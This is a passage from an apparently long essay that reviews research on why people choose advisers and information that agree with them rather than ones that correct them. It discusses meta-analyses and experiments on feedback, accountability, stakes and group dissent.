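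The evidence is also old, with a median publication year of 1981, and all but 14 of the groups came from North America or Germany. Dieter Frey was an author of the reports behind 131 of the 300 groups, including nearly all the German ones. The North American and German averages were the same (0.37), so his laboratory's methods probably did not inflate the overall figure. But several of the more detailed results, including those on expert sources, depend heavily on his work.

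Hart and colleagues treated the 300 groups as independent even though many came from the same study. When they reduced this problem by merging the groups into 211, the features they examined had much the same effects.

Publication bias is harder to rule out. If journals had rejected studies that found no preference, the published average would be too high. Hart and colleagues checked for this with a funnel plot, which shows each group's result against its size. They saw no gap among the small groups with weak results, where missing studies would have left one. They did not estimate what the average would be if any missing studies were included, as newer methods try to do. Only 15 groups came from unpublished work. The seven from dissertations and theses averaged 1.00, and the eight from other unpublished documents averaged 0.28.

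Publication bias may be a smaller problem here than elsewhere in psychology. After the skeptical review of 1965, researchers disputed whether people prefer information that agrees with them, so editors had a reason to publish studies that found no such preference. Hart and colleagues suggest this themselves, but only as a possibility.

### Other meta-analyses

Hart and colleagues overlooked an earlier meta-analysis when they wrote that all previous reviews of the subject had been qualitative. *Selective Exposure and Dissonance after Decisions* (D'Alessio and Allen, 2002) pooled 16 experiments from 1956 to 1996, with 1,922 participants in total, and found a correlation of 0.22 between dissonance and selective exposure, which corresponds to a d of about 0.45. This is a little higher than Hart and colleagues' 0.36, perhaps because D'Alessio and Allen selected only proper tests of dissonance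 theory. The two analyses cover much of the same period, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

No later meta-analysis seems to have replaced the 2009 estimate for the same choice task. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) pooled studies of partisan bias, the tendency to judge information more favorably when it suits one's political side. The average correlation was 0.245, or a d of about 0.5, and it was nearly the same for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255). Those studies measured how people evaluate information they are given, so the result cannot be used to revise the 2009 estimate of how they choose it. For memory, an earlier meta-analysis that Hart and colleagues cite found a smaller bias of 0.23, which flaws in the older experiments had probably inflated.

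More recent studies of news reading fit the result on values. *Are you always ignoring attitude-challenging messages?* reports an eye-tracking experiment in China on news that readers cared little about. Agreement with their views was not the main factor in what they read.

### Seeking agreement or avoiding disagreement

Like the rankings in Rhine's study of smokers, d cannot separate seeking agreement from avoiding disagreement. People who rate supporting articles at 6 and opposing ones at 5 are seeking agreement if they would rate a neutral article at 5, and avoiding disagreement if they would rate it at 6.

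Garrett (2009), in *Echo chambers online?*, tried to separate seeking support for one's opinion from avoiding opposition to it, using 727 readers of two partisan American news sites, the left-leaning AlterNet and the right-leaning WorldNetDaily. Each reader picked one of three issues (gay marriage, social security reform or civil liberties) and saw the headline, source and a two-line excerpt of five current news stories about it. Readers ticked as many stories as they wanted to read, so choosing one that supported their opinion did not mean giving up one that opposed it. They then said how much support for their opinion and how much opposition to it they expected in each story. Afterwards they had 15 minutes to read from the stories they had ticked, and software recorded the time they spent on each.

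Readers were modestly more likely to choose a story if they expected it to support their opinion, and only marginally less likely if they expected it to oppose their opinion. Once they had opened a story, they spent longer on it if it contained opinions they disagreed with, rather than abandoning it when they came across them.

Garrett points out that people may read an opposing argument slowly because they are looking for its flaws, so the extra time isn't necessarily a sign of open minds. The readers were also volunteers, and half of those who signed up never finished. But they had all come from partisan sites, where one would expect to find people who avoid the other side, so it is informative that they avoided it only weakly. Frey had found something similar in his experiment on reversible decisions, where the conditions changed how much people preferred supporting information but not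 how much they avoided opposing information. *Media Use, Selective Exposure, and Political Polarization*, a reference article on news audiences, likewise concludes that fears of people shutting out opposing views are overblown.

This is reassuring for articles and news sites, because a reader can choose both those that agree with her and those that don't. But a principal can often hire only one adviser. If she mildly prefers agreement, she will hire the adviser who affirms her views, even if she has no objection to disagreement. The result is the same as if she had avoided the adviser who would correct her. She might, however, accept him as a second adviser if someone else offered to pay for him.

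People sometimes avoid information, especially when it would oblige them to do something. *Ignorance by Choice (2023)*, a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants, found that 40% of participants declined easily obtainable information about how their actions would affect others, which gave them an excuse to be selfish. The Max Planck Society's *One in three people avoid information about their own health* is titled after the main result of Offer, Oglanova and colleagues, who pooled 92 studies with 564,497 participants in 25 countries. These studies measured whether people chose to know something, not which side of an argument they chose, so the results cannot be averaged with those of Hart and colleagues. A principal can also avoid information whenever she can decide without consulting anyone.

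## Experiments in which people choose their advisers

An article's title usually shows little more than which side the article takes, but an adviser also has a record. After consulting an adviser for a few months, a principal knows roughly how often he agrees with her and, if she has learned how her decisions turned out, how often he was right. In an experiment, researchers can set both rates and test whether people choose an adviser because he agrees with them or because they think he is accurate.

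### The judge-adviser task

Most research on advice uses a task in which the participant acts as a judge. She answers a question on her own, receives an adviser's answer, and then gives a final answer. The change between her two answers measures the adviser's influence. If she dates an event to 1960, hears "1950" from the adviser and settles on 1957, she has moved 30% of the way toward his answer. When there are only two possible answers, she also states how confident she is each time, so researchers can measure the adviser's influence even if she keeps her answer.

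Researchers have mostly used the task to study what people do with advice they have already received. According to Jaquiery and Yeung, people generally give advice less weight than their own opinion, especially when they feel confident, and experts influence them more than novices do.

Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) used the task to study trust, measured as an adviser's influence on participants. According to *Psychology of advisor choice*, a chapter of Jaquiery's thesis, they compared advisers who were equally accurate but agreed with participants at different rates. The adviser who agreed more often had more influence. The effect was strongest without feedback, as one would expect if participants treated agreement as a sign of accuracy.

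But the effect remained when people got feedback. They may just like agreement. The preference could also be reasonable, because a few dozen right and wrong answers are a noisy measure of an adviser's accuracy, and agreement provides a little more evidence.

### Choosing between accuracy and agreement

To study choice, Jaquiery and Yeung gave participants two advisers, both computer programs. Participants first answered a block of questions with each adviser, and then a final block in which they picked one of the two to consult on every question. The nine experiments ran online between 2018 and 2020 with 416 people, and Jaquiery and Yeung analysed data from 360 of them. They excluded most of the others for confidence ratings that varied too little or were too lopsided.

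In the dots task, two boxes of dots appeared for 0.3 seconds, and participants judged which box had more. The program adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. Participants answered 60 questions with each adviser and got no feedback. In the dates task, they judged whether an event, such as the first four-minute mile, happened before or after a given year. They were right 59% of the time and answered only 15 questions with each adviser. Only some of them saw the correct answer after each question.

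The table gives the share of choices that went to the adviser named first in each pairing.

| Pairing | Task | Feedback | Participants | Share of choices (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate over less accurate | Dots | No | 50 | 57% (52 to 61) |
| More accurate over less accurate | Dates | No | 28 | 45% (33 to 57) |
| More accurate over less accurate | Dates | Yes | 34 | 67% (57 to 78) |
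| More agreeing over less agreeing | Dots | No | 50 | 61% (57 to 65) |
| More agreeing over less agreeing | Dates | No | 35 | 63% (53 to 73) |
| More agreeing over less agreeing | Dates | Yes | 39 | 52% (42 to 62) |
| Accurate over agreeing | Dots | No | 64 | 54% (46 to 62) |
| Accurate over agreeing | Dates | No | 29 | 49% (36 to 61) |
| Accurate over agreeing | Dates | Yes | 31 | 83% (75 to 92) |

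When the advisers differed in accuracy, one was right about 80% of the time and the other about 60%. People in the dots task preferred the better adviser, choosing it 57% of the time on average, even though nobody told them who was right. They could have worked out which adviser was better from agreement, since the better one agreed with them in 63% of cases and the other in 54%. Someone who kept count over 60 questions would have identified the better adviser about four times in five, which suggests that people used this clue only weakly. In the dates task, participants knew less, so the gap in agreement was only about 4 points and they had little chance of noticing it. Feedback raised the better adviser's share of choices from 45% to 67%.

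Without feedback, people in both tasks also preferred the adviser who agreed with them more. In the dots task, both advisers were right 71% of the time, but the one who disagreed more was more useful. When either adviser disagreed with participants, they were right about half the time. When the adviser who disagreed more did agree with them, they were right in 90% of cases, compared with 77% for the other adviser, so his agreement was much better evidence that their answer was right. In the dates task, people's accuracy improved by 9 points with the adviser who disagreed more and by 4 points with the other.

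Choosing the agreeing adviser could still be a reasonable mistake. Participants could not have known that Jaquiery and Yeung had programmed the advisers' answers to depend on the participant's own, so that agreeing more did not make an adviser more accurate.

With feedback, people no longer showed a clear preference for agreement, which is some evidence that they were only using agreement to judge accuracy. But the difference between 63% and 52% was not statistically significant, and with 39 people the true figure with feedback could be as high as 62%. Even with feedback, people did not come to prefer the adviser who disagreed more, although he helped them more. The clearest preference for agreement also comes from an experiment with the dots task, the only one of the nine experiments that Jaquiery and Yeung forgot to preregister.

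### When accuracy and agreement conflict

The last three experiments come closest to a choice between an adviser who corrects people and one who affirms them. In the dots task, the accurate adviser was right 80% of the time and agreed with participants 63% of the time, while the agreeing adviser was right 63% of the time and agreed with them 80% of the time. The agreeing adviser agreed with participants equally often whether they were right or wrong, so his advice contained no information about the answer.

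In the dates task, participants placed a marker on a timeline instead of answering "before" or "after". The accurate adviser's marker was 4 years from the correct date on average and 16 years from the participant's estimate. For the agreeing adviser, these distances were reversed.

With feedback, 83% of choices went to the accurate adviser, the strongest preference in any of the nine experiments. Without feedback, people chose the two advisers about equally often. Jaquiery and Yeung had expected them to prefer the agreeing adviser. The two usual explanations, that people enjoy agreement and that they take it as a sign of accuracy, also predict that preference.

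The even split is an average over people who behaved very differently. Some consulted the accurate adviser every time, some consulted the agreeing one every time, and the rest fell in between. In the other dots experiments, most people had chosen fairly evenly, so Jaquiery and Yeung think many of these strong preferences were real and cancelled out in the average. They also say that some people may have settled on an adviser arbitrarily because they could see no relevant difference. Each person took part in only one experiment, so it isn't known whether someone who prefers agreement in one task would prefer it in another.

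Jaquiery and Yeung suggest that some participants may have become suspicious of the agreeing adviser. People tend to be more confident when they are right, so an honest adviser should agree with them more often when they feel sure than when they are guessing. The agreeing adviser endorsed their guesses just as readily. The experiments did not test this explanation directly, but if it is correct, a principal could test an adviser by asking about things on which she has only a vague hunch and seeing whether he still agrees as often as usual.

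Choosing the agreeing adviser over the accurate one made participants' answers considerably less accurate. In the first phase of the dots task, the accurate adviser's advice raised participants' accuracy by 5 points, while the agreeing adviser's lowered it by 1 point. On the timeline, the accurate adviser's advice reduced their average error by almost 10 years and the agreeing adviser's by 1.5.

The result with feedback is encouraging, but few principals get feedback of this kind. Participants saw the correct date immediately after every question, and one adviser was four times closer to it than the other. A minister may wait years to find out whether a reform worked, and even then she won't know what would have happened without it. She is more like the participants who got no feedback, who were about as likely to choose an adviser who told them nothing as one who could correct them.

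### When people know exactly how each adviser errs

Participants in these experiments had to judge the advisers from experience, and they earned nothing extra for being right. Charness and colleagues instead paid 344 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara, for correct guesses and told them exactly how often each adviser would give each answer.

Each round began with a picture of 20 orange and green balls, of which 14 to 16 were one color. The computer drew one ball, and the participant guessed its color after consulting one of two computerized advisers. In six rounds, the advisers sometimes gave false reports. One adviser was always right when the ball was green but said "green" 30% of the time when it was orange, and the other had the opposite bias. In another six rounds, the advisers never gave false reports but sometimes stayed silent. One revealed the color 70% of the time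 when the ball was green and 30% of the time when it was orange, and the other did the reverse. One randomly chosen guess was worth $10 if correct.

As in the earlier examples, someone who wants to be right should choose the supportive adviser when advisers err by making false reports, and the opposing adviser when they err by staying silent. With 14 green balls and 6 orange ones, she has a 91% chance of guessing correctly with the better adviser and a 79% chance with the worse one, whichever kind of error the advisers make.

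Participants chose the better adviser in 64% of the rounds with false reports and 52% of the rounds with silences. In two further rounds, both advisers were biased toward the same color and one was plainly more informative. Participants chose correctly 89% of the time in these rounds, which shows that they had understood the instructions. In the twelve main rounds, they chose the supportive adviser about 56% of the time, a slight preference on average, but individuals differed widely, as in Jaquiery and Yeung's experiments.

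Charness and colleagues sorted participants by the rule that best described their twelve choices, allowing up to two exceptions. They could classify 70% of participants this way, compared with 8% of simulated participants who chose at random. Of those classified, 35% chose the better adviser in both kinds of round and 35% always chose the supportive one. Another 17% always chose the opposing adviser, and 13% chose whichever adviser was more likely to give a conclusive answer, which in this experiment was always the worse choice.

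The more common color changed from round to round, so people had no view to defend, and they knew the advisers' exact error rates, so they didn't need agreement to judge them. This rules out the most familiar explanations for choosing the supportive adviser. Yet about a quarter of all participants chose that adviser nearly every time.

Participants who always chose the supportive adviser seem to have done so because of a mistake in reasoning. Charness and colleagues asked participants to write advice for a future participant, with a bonus for the most useful answer. Those who always chose the supportive adviser typically recommended the adviser who was most accurate about the more common color, because that color was more likely to come up. They overlooked that they would have guessed that color even without advice.

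People who scored higher on tests of reasoning made the mistake less often. In the top quarter, 52% of participants followed the best rule and 14% always chose the supportive adviser, compared with 13% and 30% in the bottom quarter.

People's main mistake was in choosing an adviser, and they used the better adviser reasonably well when they had one. In half of the sessions, participants also made guesses with advisers they had not chosen. By combining these guesses with participants' earlier choices, Charness and colleagues estimated how much people lost by choosing badly. Those who always chose the supportive adviser achieved 41% of the possible improvement over guessing the more common color, and would have achieved 77% if they had always had the better adviser. Participants of every type also took opposing reports seriously, giving relatively more weight to reports against the more common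 color than to reports for it.

Charness and colleagues kept the main conclusion in the 2021 published version, which reports that people sought confirmation even in a deliberately abstract setting. A principal may therefore choose advisers badly even if she wants to be right and knows how they err. She might do better if someone else assigned her an adviser or told her which one to pick. The result may not apply to advisers who can explain how sure they are, since the participants received at most one word.

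### Advisers who are reliably wrong

In *Would You Use a South-Pointing Compass?*, Naborn, André and colleagues tested whether people see that an adviser known to be usually wrong can be useful, because they can do the opposite of what it advises. In one experiment, 278 people predicted the winner of a baseball game for a bonus and could consult one of two forecasting models, one right 50% of the time and the other 30%. Most people (78%) chose the first model, although it is no better than a coin toss and betting against the second wins 70% of the time.

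The bad model would have been the better choice even if participants expected it to improve to 40% accuracy, because betting against it would still have won 60% of the time. To justify rejecting it, they would have had to think it was really no worse than chance, and the experimenters had told them otherwise.

People also undervalued disagreement on politics. In another experiment, 203 participants rated political statements. Naborn and colleagues then offered them an adviser who weakly agreed with their ratings and one who strongly disagreed, and asked whom they would contact about a new ballot measure. Participants preferred the adviser who weakly agreed, although the strongly disagreeing adviser's opinion would have been a better guide to their own.

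Dislike of people who disagree does not easily explain why someone would prefer a baseball model that agrees with them. Naborn and colleagues think a more plausible explanation is that people look for evidence that fits the possibility they have in mind, which psychologists call a positive test strategy. For example, someone looking for a film to watch thinks of a friend who likes the same films. If she wanted to rule films out, a friend with opposite tastes might come to mind more easily. Consistent with this, 728 people who imagined either choosing or rejecting a film showed a weaker preference for the agreeing adviser when they were rejecting one. The preference was also weaker when people deliberated.

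A friend with opposite tastes is useful to the principal only because he forms his opinion of a film without hearing hers. An adviser who waits for her view and then contradicts it is as uninformative as a flatterer. A correcting adviser differs from both because he disagrees only when she is wrong. These experiments show that people can reject useful information because its source usually disagrees with them or is usually wrong, but they don't show that people would turn down a correcting adviser.

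### Asking for advice with an answer in mind

Unlike questions about balls and baseball games, many of the decisions people seek advice on have no right answer. Alexis Gordon and Maurice Schweitzer studied such decisions in *Motivated Advice Seeking: Are Advice Seekers Trying to Be More Accurate?*, which Gordon listed as under review in 2025. According to The Irish Times' *The truth about financial advice* (2025), their five studies covered dilemmas such as whether to quit a job, how to pay medical bills and whether to renovate a kitchen. People sought out advisers they expected to agree with them. They also worded their questions to favor the option they preferred, which the advisers noticed.

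The figures in circulation come from TEBI's *Confirmation bias in financial advice* (2025), an article on a website that a content-marketing firm produces for financial advisers. They are best treated as provisional because they come without details that affect their meaning.

People were 43% more likely to seek advice from someone they expected to recommend their preferred option. If the 43% is a ratio between two advisers, about 59% of people chose the one expected to agree and 41% chose the other, close to the preference for agreement in Jaquiery and Yeung's experiments without feedback. If it is a difference in percentage points, the split was 71.5% to 28.5%, a much stronger preference.

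TEBI also reports that when people described their own dilemmas, they gave an average of 0.32 more reasons for their preferred option than for the alternatives. They weren't necessarily trying to influence the adviser. Someone who leans toward quitting her job probably does so because she can think of more reasons to quit, and an honest description would include them. But that description may affect the adviser in the same way as a deliberately slanted one.

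Advisers correctly identified what the person wanted to hear 63% of the time, and recommended it 70% of the time. If there were two options, guessing would have been right half the time, so most people's preferences were not obvious. The 70% may include some flattery, but it also includes cases in which the preferred option was better, or looked better because the request gave more reasons for it. One could separate these explanations by giving some advisers the facts of a dilemma without the person's description.

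People often reveal their view more directly. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024) found that people include their own thinking between 20% and 50% of the time when they ask for a numerical estimate. For example, a manager might ask, "I think this will take six weeks. What do you think?" The adviser then finds it hard to form an independent judgment, even if he has no wish to please her. If he says seven weeks, she may take this as confirmation, although he might have said twelve if she had not mentioned six. A principal who does this regularly will get more agreement from all her advisers, but she will learn less from it about how accurate they are.

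Gordon and Schweitzer's results are harder to explain by a wish for accuracy than Jaquiery and Yeung's. According to TEBI, advice that matched people's preference made them more confident and satisfied, and they rated it as more useful. An expected recommendation should raise a person's confidence a little if the adviser is independent, and much less if she chose him because she knew what he would say.

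Some of this behavior may still be reasonable, since an adviser who shares a person's preferences can serve her better, as in Letterie and Swank's model. But if she wants to quit her job because she expects to find another easily, an adviser who shares her optimism can't tell her whether it is justified.

### What people say they want in an adviser

People might choose agreeable advisers because they value agreement more than expertise, or because they don't realise how much agreement affects them. Julia Hur, Rachel Ruttan and Catherine Shea tested this by comparing people's predictions with their choices. Some of their research involved The Voice, a television singing contest whose contestants can choose their advisers from a set of coaches. *When Choosing an Adviser, People Value Positivity Over Expertise* (2020), from Carnegie Mellon University, reports that the six experiments had 1,253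 participants, including applicants to the show, people who had appeared on it, singers at a university and workers recruited online.

When people imagined choosing an adviser, they expected to rely mainly on expertise and experience. Most did not foresee that their actual choices would depend more on how positive the adviser was toward them.

Positivity differs from agreement, because a coach can be delighted with a singer and still tell her that she is flat. A coach who likes her may also put more work into her career, so contestants might have good reasons to choose an enthusiastic coach. The researchers deliberately studied advisers who give support over a long period, and some people may want encouragement as part of that support.

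However, Carnegie Mellon University reports that singers improved more with advice from a more expert adviser than with advice from one who gave more positive feedback. If the two groups were otherwise similar, the singers who followed their feelings got worse coaching by the standard that people had said they would use.

People's choices differed from their predictions because they changed what they gave weight to once they were facing a coach who praised them. Two reasonable explanations for preferring agreement are that people take a coach's warmth as a sign of his skill and that they want encouragement for its own sake, but neither explains the gap, because people could have stated those reasons beforehand. Surveys are therefore a poor guide to which advisers people will choose. A principal who says she wants an adviser to correct her may mean it, and still hire the one who was most enthusiastic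 about her plan at the interview.

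## Experiments on accuracy motives, accountability and confidence

If people who mean to hire an expert adviser hire an enthusiastic one instead, their intentions are not enough to ensure a good choice, and their circumstances may matter more. Experimenters have varied what people need information for, how much they gain by being right, whether they must justify themselves to others, and how confident they feel. Many of these experiments are decades old. The d values below come from the results that Hart and colleagues compiled, unless another source is cited.

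### Preparing for a debate

In an experiment Canon published in 1964, some participants expected to debate their decision, while others expected to write an essay supporting it. Unlike debaters, essayists mainly need arguments for their own side. Canon also compared more and less confident participants. The table gives d for each group.

| Task | More confident | Less confident |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | −0.55 | 0.23 |
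| Supporting essay | 0.32 | 1.14 |

Expecting to debate rather than write an essay lowered the bias (d) by about 0.9, whether or not people were confident. Confidence lowered it by about 0.8 for either task. Only confident people expecting a debate preferred opposing material, so reversing the bias in this experiment required both confidence and a use for the other side's arguments.

Freedman found the same effect of the task in 1965, but no effect of confidence. People with no task chose almost evenly between the two sides (d = 0.04). People expecting a debate leaned toward the other side (d of about −0.3), and people preparing to present their own view leaned toward their own side by about as much (d of about 0.35).

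Clarke and James (1967) did not find that expecting a debate reduced the preference for agreement. Their participants preferred agreement slightly more when they expected a debate (0.47) than when they expected a discussion (0.31). Unlike in the other two experiments, the issue touched on participants' values, which may explain why they preferred agreement overall but not why expecting a debate didn't reduce that preference. Perhaps they thought the best way to prepare was to strengthen their own case.

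Time pressure can strengthen the effect of expecting to express an opinion. Smith and colleagues (2007) found a d of 0.87 among people who expected to express their opinion and 0.21 among people who did not. In their second experiment, this expectation made a large difference only when people were short of time (0.99 against 0.33). With enough time, the figures were 0.26 and 0.15. A minister with ten minutes before an interview may therefore ask only for supporting points, even if she would have looked at both sides with a whole afternoon to prepare.

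Lundgren and Prislin (1998) varied people's motives more directly. Participants with an accuracy motive (d = −0.18) and the control group (−0.26) both leaned slightly toward the other side, while participants with a motive to defend their view favored their own (0.42). In a second experiment, people with both motives still favored their own side (1.24), so wanting to be accurate did not prevent the bias. That experiment had no group with only the defense motive, so we can't tell whether the accuracy motive reduced the bias.

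### Raising the stakes

People may look harder for their own mistakes when a mistake would have worse consequences for them. Lowe and Steiner (1968) had participants choose between potential dates, but only some expected to go on the date. Those participants favored information against their choice (an average d of −0.49), while the others showed almost no preference (0.02). Nemeth and Rogers (1996) also found less bias when the issue affected participants personally (about 0.2, compared with 0.5 when it did not).

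In Rosen's 1961 experiment, by contrast, students choosing between an objective and an essay exam preferred agreeing information more strongly when the choice mattered more to them (average d = 0.76) than when it mattered less (0.35). These are simple averages over a few groups, so the three experiments are at best weak evidence that stakes make people more open.

A prize for being right would be a cleaner test, because it gives people no reason to avoid the truth. Hart and colleagues describe an experiment by Jonas and Frey (2003) in which some participants expected a prize for a correct choice. But the results they list for that report compare decisions in German marks (−0.25) with decisions in euros (0.35), and they code neither group as having anything personal at stake. The description and the numbers seem to come from different experiments, so the numbers don't show what effect the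 prize had.

The experiment by Charness and colleagues provides better evidence on payment. People could win $10 for a correct guess, and many still picked the less informative adviser. A prize gives a person a reason to be right, but it doesn't help her work out which information would be useful. If she already thinks A is the better option, a report in favor of A will look more reliable to her than one against it, so trying harder may just mean reading more reports in favor of A. Fischer and colleagues found something like this when they asked people to focus on the quality of information. Those people preferred information that agreed with them even when choosing between two items.

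A debate makes it clearer what information a participant needs. She knows that her opponent will use the other side's arguments, so she has a reason to read them even if she is certain they are wrong. This is probably why making opposing information useful reverses the preference for agreeable information more readily than raising the stakes does.

In *Those unsure of own ideas more resistant to views of others*, a University of Illinois press release about the meta-analysis, Dolores Albarracín points out that people have a house inspected even when they really like it, and may get a second opinion before an operation even when they like their surgeon. The stakes are high in both cases, but they were just as high when the buyer was falling in love with the house. Now she also has a specific question, whether the house has hidden faults, and an inspector is the obvious person to answer it.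 A principal who asks "what could go wrong with this plan?" has more reason to hire a correcting adviser than one who asks for "good advice".

People's choice of news also suggests that they care about accuracy, but not consistently. In *The Demand for News*, Chopra, Haaland and Roth changed what American respondents believed about the political bias of a news outlet, and then offered them a newsletter with its articles. Respondents wanted the newsletter less only if its bias went against their own politics, although a dislike of inaccurate news should have put them off bias in either direction. The researchers estimated that accuracy and confirmation mattered about equally to respondents. As in Calvert's model, though, some of what looks like a wish for confirmation may be a judgment about which outlet is more informative.

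### Giving up money to avoid the other side

Researchers can also measure how much money people will give up to read views they agree with. In *Liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to avoid exposure to one another's opinions*, Frimer, Skitka and Motyl (2017) asked 202 Americans online whether same-sex marriage should be legal everywhere in the country. They then assigned each participant to read eight statements from the opposite side, with a chance to win $10 in a drawing. Participants could switch to eight statements from their own side, but this lowered the prize to $7.

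Most of them (63%) switched. In a repeat of the experiment with 245 new participants, 62% did. Supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage were about equally likely to switch in both experiments.

The result is often hard to interpret. Participants gave up $3 only if they won, and nobody told them their chances of winning. If there was one winner among the 202, switching cost an average of about one and a half cents. Frimer and colleagues acknowledge that the study also lacked a control group choosing between neutral texts. Some people may have switched because they found the other statements tedious, or because they didn't think $3 was worth considering.

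When no money is involved, people choose agreement about 70% of the time on political and moral issues, according to the University of Illinois release. The 63% is a little lower, which may mean that a few people changed their choice for the larger prize. But the two figures come from different studies, and the experiment can't show whether a large sum would change many more people's choices. It also rewarded people for reading something rather than for being right, so it is weak evidence about accuracy motivation. A principal who refuses a free correcting adviser would be in a similar position to these participants if she didn't expect him to improve her decisions.

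In their other studies, Frimer and colleagues asked people directly how interested they were in hearing from each side. American partisans were about as interested in hearing from supporters of the other party's candidate as in taking out the trash, though they preferred it to having a tooth pulled. They also felt they knew less about the other side's reasons than their own side's, so having already heard those reasons doesn't explain why they avoided the other side.

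A Canadian sample included 47 undecided voters, which helps to separate avoiding disagreement from seeking agreement. Compared with them, supporters of the left-wing New Democratic Party were more interested in hearing from their own side (d = 0.74) and less interested in hearing from Conservatives (d = −0.65). Conservatives were also more interested in their own side (d = 0.71), but not reliably less interested in the New Democrats (d = −0.22). There were only 28 Conservatives, so this difference between the parties may be due to chance. The New Democrats' answers show avoidance, unlike most of Garrett's findings among readers of partisan news sites. Those readers chose from stories instead of rating how much they wanted to hear from opponents.

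### Having to justify a decision

Accountability means expecting to explain one's judgment, or how one reached it, to others. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed experiments on it and concluded that it encourages self-critical thinking only under fairly specific conditions. Before they form an opinion, people need to learn that they will be accountable. They should not know the audience's views, or they can simply adopt them. The audience should be well informed, want accuracy, have a legitimate reason for asking, and care more about how people decided than about whether the decision turned out well.

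In that situation, a person has no earlier statement to defend and can't win approval by agreeing. She prepares best by thinking of objections a reasonable listener might raise. If she learns of the audience only after committing herself, she is more likely to put her effort into finding reasons why she was right.

Most experiments on information choice have studied people who had already made a decision. Schwarz, Frey and Kumpf (1980) had some participants write an essay supporting their decision, and Jonas, Frey and colleagues (2001) had some justify theirs verbally. Before choosing what to read, participants also received information that supported their decision, challenged it or, in the 2001 experiment, did both. The table gives d, and each value for the 1980 experiment is the average of two groups.

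| Information received first | Justified the decision | Did not justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 1980: supporting | −0.14 | 0.13 |
| 1980: challenging | 1.19 | 0.06 |
| 2001: supporting | 0.35 | −0.19 |
| 2001: challenging | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 2001: both | 0.40 | −1.16 |

In both experiments, people who had justified their decision showed more bias on average. But in the 1980 experiment, the essay increased bias only among people whose decision had just been challenged, as one would expect if they were defending themselves. In the 2001 experiment, justification made no such difference after a challenge, and its effect was largest among people who had heard both sides. The average effect is therefore more believable than any account of who is affected.

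These findings fit Lerner and Tetlock's review, because justifying a decision after making it is close to the opposite of what they recommend. If a principal learns before seeing any proposals that an audit committee will ask how she compared them, she has a reason to look for weaknesses in each one. If she learns about the committee after announcing the winner, and expects it to ask why she chose that proposal, she has a reason to collect the proposal's good points.

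The meta-analysis Albarracín led with Hart counted expecting to justify one's view to an audience as a form of commitment, and commitment was associated with more bias. She seems to contradict this in the University of Illinois release, where she says that people who may have to defend their ideas publicly, such as politicians, are more motivated to learn what their opponents think. Both can be true if the audiences are different. A politician facing opponents needs to know their arguments, as Canon's debaters did, even though she took her position long ago. A manager who has to reassure her own board mainly needs arguments in her favor.

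Accountability may therefore work largely by changing which information is useful. It should lead a principal to choose a correcting adviser if the people she answers to will raise objections or ask how she looked for them, and an affirming adviser if they only want to hear that she is confident. This explanation fits the results above, but none of the experiments directly compared the two kinds of audience, and much of the research that Lerner and Tetlock reviewed measured how people reasoned about evidence rather than which evidence they chose.

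A field study by Janis and Rausch (1970) is consistent with it. They asked young men about a pledge to resist the Vietnam draft. Those who had signed it were seriously committed, yet they leaned very slightly toward material against their position (d = −0.14). They could expect to meet many people who thought they were wrong.

### Searching on someone else's behalf

People seem to search more even-handedly for others than for themselves. Jonas and Frey (2003) compared people making a personal decision with people acting as advisers. In one experiment, d was 0.24 and 0.63 for the two groups who decided for themselves, and −0.08 and 0.10 for the two groups of advisers. In another, it was 0.36 for personal decisions and −0.13 for advisers. Advisers have less reason to defend a choice because someone else will live with the result.

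This advantage can disappear when the adviser has to take responsibility. In a gift-choosing experiment by Jonas, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2005), people who chose for themselves strongly preferred supporting information (d = 2.24). The preference was much weaker among those who only made a recommendation to someone else (d = 0.76), and strongest among those who made a binding decision for someone else (d = 2.76).

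Their second experiment shows why. Some participants expected to meet the person they were acting for, and others did not.

| Role | No meeting expected | Meeting expected |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a recommendation | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Makes the decision | −0.81 | 1.14 |

People who made the decision preferred information against their choice when they expected no meeting, but information supporting it when they expected one. Expecting a meeting made hardly any difference to people who had only made a recommendation, perhaps because the other person could still reject it. The most likely explanation is that people who have decided for someone else want to be able to show that they decided well.

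Being observed does not always have this effect. In the meta-analysis, people whose views and choices were not anonymous were slightly less biased than anonymous participants (0.32 against 0.45). Hart and colleagues suggest that the people who were not anonymous wanted to look fair. The difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other features of the studies. People who are observed are probably more likely to look for both sides if they think their audience admires open-mindedness rather than decisiveness.

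This is an argument for a principal to have someone else select her advisers. That person should be able to recommend candidates without having to defend her policy to anyone. An outside committee is better placed to do this than a chief of staff who will have to explain to the principal face to face why he hired a difficult adviser. However, participants in these experiments chose information for another person, and none of them had to choose an adviser who might offend that person.

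### Real and staged dissent in groups

Many principals decide with colleagues, who may disagree with them. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*, studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups, all three members had favored the same option beforehand, while in others one member disagreed with the other two. The experimenters also had some groups use devil's advocacy, in which a person argues against the favored option regardless of their own view.

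Real disagreement was better than staged disagreement at preventing a biased search for information, partly because it made groups less confident in their preferred option. A group that knows its critic is only playing a role can stay just as confident.

This is a problem for a principal who wants the benefits of a correcting adviser without hiring one. She might ask a loyal assistant to argue against her plan, but if both know that he agrees with it, his objections may not lead her to look for more information. Devil's advocacy might still improve the decision in other ways, such as by raising an objection nobody had thought of. It is also much easier to arrange than real disagreement when everyone in the office agrees.

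### Confidence in being able to defend a view

The group experiment suggests that less confidence leads to a more balanced search, while Canon's suggests the opposite. The two experiments may concern different kinds of confidence. Albarracín and Mitchell (2004), in *The Role of Defensive Confidence in Preference for Proattitudinal Information*, studied defensive confidence, the belief that one could answer the other side's arguments.

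The researchers measured people's confidence that they could defend their views with twelve statements, such as "I can defend my points of view when I want to", which people rated from 1 to 5. Scores were fairly stable over two weeks (a correlation of 0.83). People who felt able to defend their view on one issue, such as the death penalty, also tended to feel able to on others, such as gun control or the university's football team. Those at ease with public speaking scored higher (a correlation of 0.47), but scores were only weakly related to verbal intelligence (0.14), so this confidence is not necessarily a good guide to how well people would defend their views.

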